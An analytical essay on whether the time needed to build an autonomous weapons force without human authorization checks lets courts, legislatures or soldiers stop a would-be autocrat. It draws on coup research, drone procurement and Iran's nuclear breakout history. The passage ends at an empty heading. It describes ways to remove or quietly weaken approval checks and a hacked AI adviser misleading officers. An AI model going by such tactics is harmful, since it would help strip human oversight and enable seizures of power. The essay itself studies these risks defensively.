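# Whether a delay in building an unchecked automated force gives the opposition time to act

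## The claim that a delay protects against an unchecked automated force

An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without a person guiding each attack. Some are already in use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, cites reports to the UN Security Council of drones that tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya on their own. Most of the debate about these weapons is about whether they would make war between states more or less humane, and whether they would make governments readier to fight. Less has been written about their use inside a country, where a ruler with enough of them could hold on to power without the soldiers and police that every earlier ruler has relied on.

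One proposed safeguard is an authorization check, a built-in requirement that people other than the ruler approve before an automated weapon will use force. A ruler can try to get around the check by building an unchecked automated force, meaning drones, robots and other weapons that act on one person's orders, with no approval requirement and no soldiers who could refuse. Building such a force takes time, and a defender of the check can argue that this delay is itself a protection. During the delay, a court can rule, a legislature can impeach, an election can take place, or officers can change sides.

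The argument depends on the rebuild delay, which is the time from the start of work on an unchecked replacement until enough of it is in service to overcome resistance. Opponents can use only the time left after they have noticed the work and agreed on what it means. No ruler is known to have tried to build such a replacement yet, so the evidence comes from governments that depended on human enforcers and from ordinary weapons programs. It applies to automated forces only where there is some reason to think it should.

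### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

A ruler who wants a protest broken up has to send people to do it, and they sometimes refuse. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch (2012) listed leaders who lost power, or failed to take it, because troops would not fire on their own people: the communist plotters who tried to restore the Soviet order in 1991, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. In South Korea in 2024, several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Their refusal probably prevented something worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI on society.

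Malinowski picked his cases because the troops refused, so the cases do not show how often troops refuse. He also wrote that even Syria's Bashar al-Assad had to reckon with a breaking point in his army, but Assad stayed in power for twelve more years.

Even soldiers who never refuse an order limit a ruler, because they want something in return. Heather Roff made this argument in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, drawing on the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's theory of how leaders survive. In that theory, a leader stays in office by keeping the support of a group called the "winning coalition". Its members expect money, rank or favors, and a leader who stops providing them has reason to fear the people with guns. Roff argues that autonomous weapons, connected to systems that track faces, movements and online activity, require no such rewards. A ruler who had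 these weapons could also use fear instead of rewards to keep the remaining members of the coalition obedient.

Roff considers two objections. The first is that rulers need bureaucracies as well as gunmen. She answers that every system of oppression so far has relied on human beings, so nobody has seen how one without them would fare. This leaves the question open, because a lack of precedents gives no more reason to expect such a regime to last than to fall. The second objection is that populations living under terror eventually rise up. Roff concedes more to this one. She writes that they may, but that some rulers might survive through automated violence, depending on the type of regime, its resources and foreign aid, and its technology.

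Automation would help a ruler well before it was complete. A reader's comment under Roff's post describes hypothetical riot-control robots that people still supervise remotely. The operators could refuse orders, but there would be far fewer of them than the police they replaced, and digital records would show what each of them did. They could also work in a handful of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could watch many unarmed staff.

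In the United States, the obstacle is mostly loyalty. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. A president would therefore get little help with an illegal seizure of power. If robots fully replaced soldiers, whoever wrote their software would decide in advance whom they obey. Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal today to program such robots to follow only the commander in chief.

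### The check, and the objection that a ruler can leave it out

An authorization check is meant to restore the possibility of refusal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, has the fullest description of how one might work. They suggest that large groups of autonomous weapons should act on an order only after several people have approved it, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. A second design keeps the ordinary chain of command. Each junior officer controls a small group of weapons, and a general can command the weapons only through those officers. They also want an off-switch that people can operate remotely and that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

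Requiring people to approve an automated force's orders restores only part of the check that automation removes. An army contains thousands of people who might refuse orders, leak plans, desert, or take their weapons over to the other side. The people who approve orders for an automated force may number a dozen, and they can only withhold consent. A ruler can replace or threaten a dozen people more easily than an army.

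The check also has to survive tampering. The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that machines that reject an order to overthrow democracy are no use if someone can illegally reprogram them to accept it. He wanted rival factions to jointly audit the machines' governing principles and a large supermajority to approve those principles.

Even if the checks built into weapons all work, the ruler can still order other weapons that lack them. Malinowski anticipated this problem in his Human Rights Watch essay, where he considered programming robots to follow the laws of war and remarked that unscrupulous governments could "turn the ethical switch off".

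Recent American practice gives the objection some force. Davidson and his co-authors had hoped that contracts would help, because a government alone cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service. But a government can refuse to buy on those terms. By March 2026, the US government had begun requiring that AI be available for "any lawful use" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The country's rules on autonomous weapons also offer little protection, because they consist of a Defense Department directive which, as Forethought's policy article points out, the department could rescind at any time. So an American president who wanted weapons without a check might not have to break a law to get them.

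The usual reply is that building an unchecked automated force would take a long time and people would notice. Forethought accepts that this is true today. According to its 2025 report, building a significant military force is currently "inherently slow and visible" because it takes many people a long time, and somebody would shut down a private army long before it could challenge a national one. The private army example makes the reply seem somewhat stronger than it is, because a head of state who builds a force is the person who would normally shut one down, and already has a budget, secrecy laws and a procurement office. The report lists a head of state who abuses procurement to create a personal guard among the people who might try.

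The report also gives reasons to doubt that the obstacle will last. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons and that only a few people can use. It estimates that such a system could do more thinking on military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once machines can do the physical work too, there will be no factory workers who could reveal the project. In one of the report's scenarios, a company's chief executive already owns a large base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government moves to break up the company, the executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones and uses them to disable military and government leaders.

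The scenario requires both quick design and quick, secret production, which may not become possible at the same time. Very capable software is enough for quick design, but quick, secret production also requires robots that can run a factory, and a supply of parts that nobody outside is watching.

### The parts of the rebuild delay

A ruler who wants an unchecked force has to obtain control software without the check, refit existing weapons or make new ones, test them, and get them into service. These times do not simply add up, because programmers can work while factories build. A rough model is

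rebuild delay = the longer of (software, hardware) + testing + fielding.

In a hypothetical case, software takes six months and hardware, built at the same time, takes five. Testing then takes one month and fielding two, so the total delay is nine months. Cutting the software work to a week would still leave a delay of eight months, because the hardware would still take five.

**Software.** There seems to be no public estimate of how long it would take to write control software for an unchecked force, but AI could probably shorten this part of the work the most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what happens when AI speeds up research, argues that progress will accelerate most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, and less where researchers must wait for slow or expensive experiments. A ruler may not need much new software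 anyway, because someone who has the source code of the checked weapons and can install a changed version only needs to remove the approval step.

How much time refitting existing machines saves over building new ones depends on where the designers put the check. If the check is a few lines in a program that the manufacturer can update remotely, refitting could be nearly as quick as editing the program and leave almost no delay. If it is in a physical component that will not release the weapon without several people's cryptographic keys, someone has to make replacement parts and technicians have to open every machine to install them. The argument from delay is therefore much stronger for a check in hardware.

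The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program provides good recent figures on the manufacture of small drones. The Department of War describes it as a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap one-way attack drones made in the United States. As of March 2026, the program planned to order 30,000 drones from the winners of a first competition for delivery within five months, on the way to more than 300,000 by 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026).

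Component shortages delayed deliveries. The schedule called for all 22,320 drones on order to arrive within four and a half months, but by August 25, more than five months on, the eleven companies had delivered 13,440 and only three had finished, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The Pentagon had warned in written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the first order might strain the makers of American components and their suppliers. It still planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a second competition, as Harper reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

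The American program, run by a rich government in a hurry, got roughly 13,000 small drones in a little over five months. A ruler might do better by importing parts, which the program is designed to avoid. Better AI would not have produced the missing components unless it also ran the factories that make them. A country that already had large automated plants for civilian drones or robots might not face the same delay, so Forethought wants oversight of any factory that someone could quickly and discreetly convert to making weapons.

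The drones in these orders are also not yet an unchecked force. They are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies into the target by watching a video feed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that a person can control only one traditional weapon at a time, and the same is true of these drones. Without autonomous software, a ruler with 13,000 of them still needs many pilots, any of whom may refuse.

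Bigger machines take years to deliver. The US Air Force aims to have 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in 2026 that major American weapons programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and even the Pentagon's rapid route allows five years. Those figures describe advanced weapons that the Pentagon buys under peacetime rules. A ruler whose targets are crowds and a few government buildings can do without most of that, so the figures for small drones are the better guide to what opponents would face.

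In the first Drone Dominance competition, military operators flew and scored drones from 25 companies at Fort Benning, Georgia, in about two weeks. That is a fair indication of how long it takes to test whether a small drone flies and hits its target. Testing whether thousands of autonomous weapons can tell the ruler's friends from the ruler's enemies in a crowded city is harder, and there is no comparable figure for how long it would take. Simulation could replace some of the trials. A ruler indifferent to civilian deaths could skip others, though probably not those that test whether the weapons might attack their owner.

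Fielding weapons also means getting them to their bases and having people or machines to charge, arm and repair them. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, received over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 sea drones during 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Nearly all the rest of the 25,000 systems in the title defend against drones. This suggests that a military with bases and supply lines already in place would need months to field the first useful batch and about a year to field a varied force.

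Shulman observed in 2024 that robots could not yet maintain automated tanks and planes. As long as that holds, a ruler who automates a force to avoid relying on people still needs mechanics and armorers, who can refuse to work.

### Five premises

The claim that the rebuild delay protects a country can be set out as five premises.

1. Replacing the checked force takes a substantial time.
2. Opponents learn of the work early enough.
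3. At least one remedy fits into the time that is left. A remedy is anything that could stop the ruler: an election, a court ruling, an impeachment, defections, mass protest or foreign pressure.
4. The ruler cannot disable the remedies in the meantime.
5. Opponents act.

If any of them is false, the claim fails, because the ruler still has the force when the delay ends. The check might still do some good, for instance by deterring a leader who would seize power only if it were easy, but that is a separate argument.

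How long the replacement takes depends on how much force is enough, which may be surprisingly little. Forethought notes that a few battalions have carried out successful coups when they could keep other units from intervening. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that 10 percent of the machines would suffice if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

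This is a problem for the authorization check, because checked weapons do nothing when nobody approves an order. If the check only blocks the ruler's orders, those weapons stay idle while the new force takes the capital. They could resist it only if their design also let someone other than the ruler order them into action. Otherwise, the relevant delay is the time it takes to build a fraction of an army, which the figures for small drones suggest could be months.

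When a government builds an automated force openly, outsiders can see that it is buying drones, but not whether the software contains an approval step. In October 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was publicly seeking $50 billion from Congress to scale up autonomous systems, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The Drone Dominance Program also has a public website that tracks deliveries. But many governments now buy drones for ordinary military reasons, so the purchases alone don't show that a force will be unchecked.

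*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that people and institutions do not speed up when technology does. One of its examples is the US drug regulator, which has to announce certain advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and kept to a slow schedule even for a COVID vaccine. Election dates and court procedures are similar. If AI halves the rebuild delay but an impeachment takes as long as before, an impeachment that would once have finished within the delay may no longer do so.

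Forethought also describes how a ruler could use advanced AI to find legal loopholes, spread targeted disinformation and dismantle constitutional checks while keeping plausible deniability. The ruler could do all of this while the factories are still building the force.

Opponents may also fail to act when they are many and well informed. Davidson draws here on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, which argues that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side. Officers who privately dislike a new ruler will go along if each believes the others support the ruler and asking them is dangerous. Singh wrote about soldiers facing a coup already under way. Opponents watching a slow build-up have more time to learn what others think, but they too may wait for someone else to move first.

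A claim that needs five premises to be true can be weaker than it sounds. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. But the premises are probably not independent. A ruler with a large private lead in AI could build faster, employ fewer potential witnesses and outmaneuver the courts. The premises would therefore tend to fail together when a ruler has such a lead and hold together when no ruler does. With the same 80 percent for each, the chance that all five were true would then be between 33 and 80 percent.

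## How much of the delay the opposition can use

A rebuild delay of 18 months does not give opponents 18 months to act. At first they can see no sign of the work, and the time that passes before they can is the ruler's head start. Once a sign appears, they still have to agree on what it means, and the time until enough of them do is the recognition lag. What remains is the usable time:

U = D − s − r,

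where U is the usable time, D the rebuild delay, s the head start and r the recognition lag. A remedy that takes time T can work only if T is no greater than U. Even a remedy that is quick enough may fail, because a ruler can ignore a court ruling that arrives in good time.

Suppose the rebuild takes 18 months, and opponents see nothing for the first six and then need four more to agree on a response. They have 18 − 6 − 4 = 8 months left, which is enough for a remedy that takes six months but not for one that takes a year. Now suppose AI halves the rebuild time to nine months and the period when opponents see nothing to three, but they still need four months to agree. The usable time falls by three quarters, to 9 − 3 − 4 = 2 months, although the delay fell by only half.

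The usable time falls faster because the recognition lag costs opponents four months however long the build takes. If they always miss the first third of the work, then s = D/3 and the formula becomes U = (2/3)D − r. With r at four months, it gives these results:

| Rebuild delay (months) | Head start | Recognition lag | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
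| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A ruler who could build the force in less than six months would have it in service while opponents were still arguing about what they had seen.

The table assumes that the head start shrinks in proportion to the build time, which may overstate how much time opponents have to act. How long the work stays hidden depends largely on how many people see it, and automation reduces that number. If AI halved the build to nine months, but opponents still saw nothing for the first six and then took four to agree that the force was a threat, U would be 9 − 6 − 4 = −1. The force would be ready a month before they agreed. But building faster could also expose a ruler, because suppliers and rival buyers will notice orders for a year's worth of motors and batteries needed within three months.

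The head start also depends on what opponents treat as a warning sign. A Washington Institute monograph on Iran's nuclear program separates leading indicators of a plan to build a bomb, such as moving highly enriched uranium to sites that inspectors do not cover, from lagging ones, such as manufacturing the bomb itself. Lagging indicators may come too late for a response. For an automated force, a leading indicator might be an order that takes the approval software away from its usual maintainers, and a lagging one would be armed drones over the capital. Watching for leading indicators shortens the head start, but these indicators have more possible innocent explanations, so opponents will probably spend some of the time they gain arguing about what the signs mean.

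The recognition lag varies by remedy, and the remedies that need the most people start last. One convinced plaintiff can file a lawsuit. An impeachment has to wait for a majority of legislators, and soldiers considering changing sides want to know that other soldiers think the same. An election needs nobody's agreement to start because its date is usually fixed, so its usefulness depends on how likely that date is to fall within the usable time.

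### Whether AI could speed up recognition

If AI speeds up the ruler's factories, it might also speed up the opponents' thinking. Suppose it halves the recognition lag to two months, along with everything else. The usable time is then U = 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 months. That is more than the two months left if the recognition lag doesn't shrink, but it is half the original eight, and the delay has also halved. To keep all eight months with a nine-month build and a three-month head start, opponents would have to agree on what was happening two months before the first sign of it.

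A large cut in the lag also looks unlikely, because finding things out takes up only part of it. AI could compare satellite pictures of factories, read thousands of procurement records, or search leaked source code for a missing approval step, and it might do in days what takes analysts weeks. But people then have to accept the findings. Allan Krass, writing about treaty verification in 1985 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that judging a violation usually takes far more than a satellite photograph of a forbidden object. He thought the judgment was much more subjective and could not be separated from the politics around it.

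A ruler can influence those politics. Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington research center, described how states use disinformation, cyberattacks and soldiers without insignia to change the situation on the ground while their rivals are still looking for proof of who is responsible. In *Bad Idea* (2021), she argued against relying on detection alone to deter such states, because the technical means were weak and the threat to respond was not credible. Better AI would help with the technical means, but it would do less to sway a legislator who has seen the evidence and would rather not break with the ruler.

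If the ruler has the only good AI system, AI may well lengthen the time the opposition takes to recognize the threat. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that a coup already has broad support. A ruler who controlled such a system could use it during a slow build to reassure everyone who asked about the drones. Forethought recommends giving the legislature and outside auditors access to strong AI, and buying military systems from several suppliers. If the opponents' AI is as good as the ruler's, they might recognize the threat somewhat sooner.

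### A public refusal and a silent build

The recognition lag depends even more on what the ruler does first. Suppose a ruler who needs 18 months to build an unchecked force first orders the existing checked force to break up a protest. The people who hold the approvals refuse, as several South Korean commanders refused orders in 2024, and the refusal becomes public before the ruler starts work on a replacement. Opponents already know what the ruler wants a force for, and they have a reason to look for the factory. If they begin to act at once, s and r are both zero and they have the full 18 months. If they spend a month arguing about whether the order was lawful, they have 17.

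The second ruler gives no such order until the replacement is ready. With the earlier figures for the head start and the recognition lag, opponents have eight months. If the ruler hides the work completely, opponents first learn of it when the new force attacks. The head start is then the full 18 months, and U is −4. Two rulers with the same factories and the same rebuild delay can therefore leave their opponents anywhere from no time to a year and a half to act.

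A refusal matters so much because the later evidence is ambiguous without it. Suppose opponents put the chance that their ruler plans to seize power at 2 percent. They think a ruler with such a plan would certainly buy a large number of drones, and one without it would do so half the time for ordinary military reasons. By Bayes' rule, the purchase raises their estimate only to about 4 percent, hardly enough to start an impeachment. If a refused order to fire on protesters had already raised the estimate to 60 percent, the same purchase would raise it to 75 percent. The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend much on them, because a purchase that innocent rulers often make too can do little to change the minds of people who start out trusting their ruler.

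An authorization check therefore gives the opposition the most time when the ruler is in a hurry or wrongly expects the approvers to agree. It gives much less when the ruler is patient. It also helps little if the refusal stays secret, which might happen because a dozen officials with security clearances could face prison for describing an order they had refused. Automatically sending a record of every refused order to a court or a legislative committee would make refusals harder to hide.

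### Iklé's question

The same problem arose in arms control when governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Much of the debate was about whether anyone could detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this was only half of the problem, as he explained in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). In an earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he had argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it also expected the consequences to outweigh what it gained by cheating.

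*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews Iklé's article in detail. Iklé warned that even near-certain detection would not stop a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought that an injured government might let a violation pass to protect other policies that seemed more important. A member of a ruler's own party who wants a tax bill passed faces much the same choice about whether to oppose the automated force.

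Iklé distinguishes between two kinds of military response to a violation. Restorative measures put the injured side back where it would have been without the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off. Iklé thought restorative measures were a weak deterrent. A government that expects nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it gains if its violation goes undetected and loses nothing if it is caught.

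A court order to scrap a half-built unchecked force is a restorative measure that leaves the ruler in office. The ruler can then try again with the designs and engineers from the first attempt, so the second delay will be shorter. Removing the ruler from office, a punitive measure, is more likely to end the danger. But it is slower and needs more people to agree, so it is less likely to happen in the time the opposition can use.

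Forty years later, Roberts found that much had improved. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of which had inspectors or standing committees to deal with suspected violations. But he also described two difficulties that Iklé had not foreseen, and both would lengthen the recognition lag for an automated force.

The line between what is allowed and what is forbidden can be unclear. Weapons with and without an authorization check can look alike, just as defensive research, which the treaty on biological weapons permits, can look like the offensive research it forbids. Nuclear tests are easier to classify because a country either explodes a device or does not.

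People may also distrust whoever brings the evidence. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to persuade many of its own allies, who concluded that Washington could not keep its evidence straight. Roberts adds that allies must often have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. An opposition party should expect at least as much trouble convincing the ruler's supporters as a superpower had convincing its allies.

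### Breakout and sneak-out

Nuclear weapons specialists call it a breakout when a country uses facilities that inspectors know about and races to finish a bomb before anyone can stop it. They call it a sneak-out when the country uses secret facilities. Breakout time is only the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning the uranium into a working weapon takes longer.

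In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Washington Institute, 2015), Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated how much warning each route would give. He treated breakout time as the sum of a detection time and an action time. This is nearly the same as the formula for usable time, except that his detection time combines the head start and part of the recognition lag.

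If Iran did not try to hide a violation at its known sites, Heinonen thought that inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst and that the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did hide it, inspectors would depend on samples of dust and other material from the sites, and the laboratory results would take at least two months. After a suspicious result, inspectors would need at least another month to take more samples and get explanations from Iran. Heinonen estimated that other governments would then have only three or four months left to act, partly because he calculated that the deal then under discussion might allow a breakout in seven or eight months, rather than the official figure of a year.

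He could give no such figures for a sneak-out, because it starts without anyone noticing. His list of past surprises includes a Soviet centrifuge program that went undetected for years. It also includes South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and dismantled its program before the IAEA saw it, so its head start lasted longer than the whole build.

Heinonen also described a mixture of the two, in which Iran would do most of the enrichment at a known plant and finish it at a small secret one. This is probably the closest parallel to the danger from automated weapons. A ruler could buy thousands of drones in public, with the check installed, and have a small team remove it later. The long, visible part of the work would look innocent, and the incriminating part might take weeks. The rebuild delay would seem to opponents to be many months, but they would have no grounds for alarm until it was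 nearly over.

A country can also move slowly enough that no single step provokes a response, which Heinonen called "creep-out". A ruler could weaken an authorization check the same way, for instance by lowering the number of required approvals from seven to five and later exempting weapons that guard government buildings. People would argue anew about whether each change mattered, so the recognition lag might never end.

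### The year in the Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the best-known attempt to build a delay of a chosen length into an agreement. Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, and other governments lifted sanctions in return. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, promised in his *Remarks on Nuclear Deal With Iran* (2015) that breakout time would rise to at least one year and stay there for at least ten years. Breakout time had been two to three months when negotiations began in 2013, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Iranian Nuclear Crisis*.

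Washington considered the year long enough to detect a violation and take diplomatic or military action, according to Heinonen and Henderson's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, repeated the claim on the deal's first anniversary in a statement that The Iran Primer reproduced. He wrote that if Iran's program turned out not to be peaceful, the world would have "more than enough time to respond".

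In an op-ed called *The Iran Time Bomb* (2015), the critics Michael Hayden, Heinonen and Ray Takeyh went through what would have to happen in that year. American intelligence agencies might need months to confirm a report before their director would take it to the president. The IAEA would then ask Iran for access to the suspect site, and Iran would question the evidence and offer partial access, which could take months more. The UN Security Council, where Russia and China hold vetoes, would then need at least a few more months to agree. Only then could new sanctions begin, and they would need time to hurt. If each of the three stages took three months, nine of the twelve months would pass before the first new sanction.

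They admitted that the United States could skip the Security Council and use force, but pointed out that it had never done so over a violation of an arms control agreement. They also expected Iran to cheat in small steps that never quite justified a crisis. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) questioned the length of the delay itself, because the negotiators did not seem to be demanding inspections thorough enough to show that Iran had no significant stock of undeclared centrifuges. A breakout time calculated from the known centrifuges would be too long if there were others. In the same way, a rebuild delay calculated from the known drone factories would be too long if there were hidden ones.

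Iran never rushed to build a bomb, so the one-year breakout time was never tested. The United States left the deal in 2018. From May 2019 Iran openly dropped its commitments one after another, and by February 2021 it had stopped carrying out any of them, according to an IAEA account that Ford (2025) quotes. In June 2022 it removed the agency's monitoring equipment. By November, the Arms Control Association reports, breakout time was under seven days.

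Iran's breakout time became too short for the inspectors. A senior American diplomat, quoted anonymously by the conflict research organization Crisis Group, warned that it was approaching the "margin of error", since the IAEA visited in person only about once a week and Iran was bad at keeping the cameras on. Eric Brewer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called for daily visits to the enrichment sites, according to NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program's Entry Into Dangerous New Territory*. As in the worked example, the build got faster and an inspection schedule that had once been adequate stopped giving any warning.

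It was also unclear whether diplomacy could restore the earlier one-year breakout time. Iran had learned how to enrich uranium to 60 percent, and no agreement could undo that knowledge. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that this progress could soon make a return to one year difficult or impossible.

Measured by breakout time, the measure the deal's supporters had used, the usable time had run out by late 2022. Yet Iran still had no bomb in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. One reason is that breakout time covers only the uranium, and the diplomat whom Crisis Group quoted estimated that the rest of the work would take perhaps another year or two. Another is that breakout time doesn't account for what a country intends to do, as the Arms Control Association (2024) points out. The Washington Institute's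 *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* described Iran as preferring slow progress to a dash that might provoke an attack. Opponents can therefore infer from a short delay how little warning they would get if the ruler decided to act, but not whether the ruler will.

Israeli and American leaders had been warning about Iran's program for more than three decades (Maloney, *What Comes After the 12-Day War*), so a failure to recognize the threat was not what held them back. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, attributes the timing of the strikes mostly to other changes. Earlier fighting had weakened Iran's missile forces, its air defenses and its allies in the region. Israel had excellent intelligence, and probably trusted that it would learn of a decision to build a bomb in time to strike. Above all, the Trump administration was willing to approve an attack that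 the Biden administration had opposed.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that were known to be running. Brewer describes a second, larger attack in February 2026, meant to bring down the government. But Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported in October that the IAEA had been shut out of key sites since the first strikes. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the agency's board that the agency had been unable to keep track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that some of that uranium is close to weapons grade and that Iran has not said what happened to it. The attacks set the known program back, but the loss of inspections would give any secret attempt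 to rebuild a longer head start.

### Opponents without an army

Israel and the United States, which stopped Iran from moving further, both had nuclear weapons and stronger conventional forces than Iran. Iran's police could not arrest their leaders, and the two governments needed nobody in Iran to cooperate once they had decided to act. They could therefore still act when Iran's breakout time was only a few days. A country's domestic opposition usually has no such option. Its remedies depend on courts, legislatures and soldiers that the ruler can pressure, and most take far longer than an air raid, so a delay that gives an air force enough time may be much too short for a legislature to act.

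The ruler may also control the agencies responsible for detecting such a force. In the procedure that Hayden and his co-authors described, the director of national intelligence confirms the evidence and takes it to the president. If the president is the one building the force, the procedure ends there, and opponents have to rely on leaks, journalists and whatever a legislative committee can find out. They would also be looking for a missing approval step, which leaves less of a trace than enriched uranium, whose particles inspectors can find in a dust sample.

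In other respects a domestic opposition is better placed than the IAEA was. Its members live in the country, and some may work in the factories or sit on the committees that approve the funding. A court can compel officials to hand over documents, whereas the IAEA had to negotiate with Iran for access. The opposition can also start an impeachment without first winning over Russia and China. In a country where the press and the courts still work, these advantages could make the head start considerably shorter than it would be for a secret nuclear program. But the advantages depend on institutions that the ruler has strong reason to weaken during the build.

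Foreign governments could still use force, as they did against Iran, but they would have less reason to. Roberts noticed that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations of the nuclear treaty, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's, because the weapons did not threaten them. A force of small drones built to control a ruler's own capital threatens the neighbors much less than a nuclear bomb does.

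## Rulers who prepare before anyone can object

A delay protects people only if opponents learn of a ruler's preparations while they can still stop them. Two presidents' attempts to seize power help test whether they do. In South Korea in 2024, a president sent troops to parliament, and investigators and judges still disagree about whether he had been preparing for more than a year or for two days. In France in 1851, a president prepared much of his coup in public. The legislature discussed the danger but voted against giving itself troops, and he soon dissolved it.

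### Secret work, open work and routine appointments

Rulers can prepare in secret, openly while claiming an innocent purpose, or through appointments that each look routine. Each method leaves opponents less time to act, but in a different way.

Building the force in secret lengthens a ruler's head start because opponents can't see the work. Once it is exposed, though, they may recognize its purpose fairly quickly. A government with an undeclared drone factory has fewer innocent explanations than one that buys drones in public, and it also has to explain why it hid the factory. But a military that keeps many weapons programs classified can always say that this was another one.

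A ruler who builds the force openly for an innocent stated purpose, such as defense against a foreign enemy, gets almost no head start because the budget and the factory are public. But opponents then argue about the purpose, perhaps until the force is ready. The stated purpose may even be true. A country with a hostile neighbor needs drones whoever governs it, and a ruler can order them for defense and decide only later to use them at home. In that case, an investigator would find no plan for domestic use during the build, because none would exist yet.

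Appointments are also visible as soon as the ruler announces them, but they are hard to interpret because every leader appoints trusted people. Suppose opponents again start with a 2 percent estimate of the chance of a coup, and a ruler who is preparing one is 1.5 times as likely as other rulers to give a particular post to an old friend. One such appointment raises the estimate to about 3 percent, and ten make a coup look more likely than not. At one appointment a month, the recognition lag is ten months.

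Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats each appointment as independent evidence. A ruler who just likes working with old friends will give them all ten posts. Opponents who know this could reasonably keep their estimate close to 3 percent after seeing ten appointments.

A ruler can also use appointments to hide other preparations, by replacing an official who would have refused to sign an order or told a legislative committee about it.

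### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

Yoon Suk Yeol won South Korea's presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point. His conservative party had no majority in the National Assembly, and the opposition won the April 2024 legislative election in a landslide. On the night of December 3, 2024, he declared martial law, banned all political activity and sent soldiers and police to the Assembly and the election commission. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, classifies this as an attempted self-coup, meaning that a leader already in office tried to seize extra powers illegally.

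The soldiers took the election commission's offices but never got into the Assembly's main hall. According to GIGA, they mobilized late, and some refused orders or stalled, though many others complied. Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his rush to the building and called on people to defend it, and the crowd that came got in the soldiers' way. Inside, 190 lawmakers, some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The vote came within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring martial law.

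The Assembly impeached him on December 14, which suspended him from office. Hundreds of security agents protected him in his residence, and investigators could not detain him until January 15. On April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him. In February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

### When Yoon began to prepare

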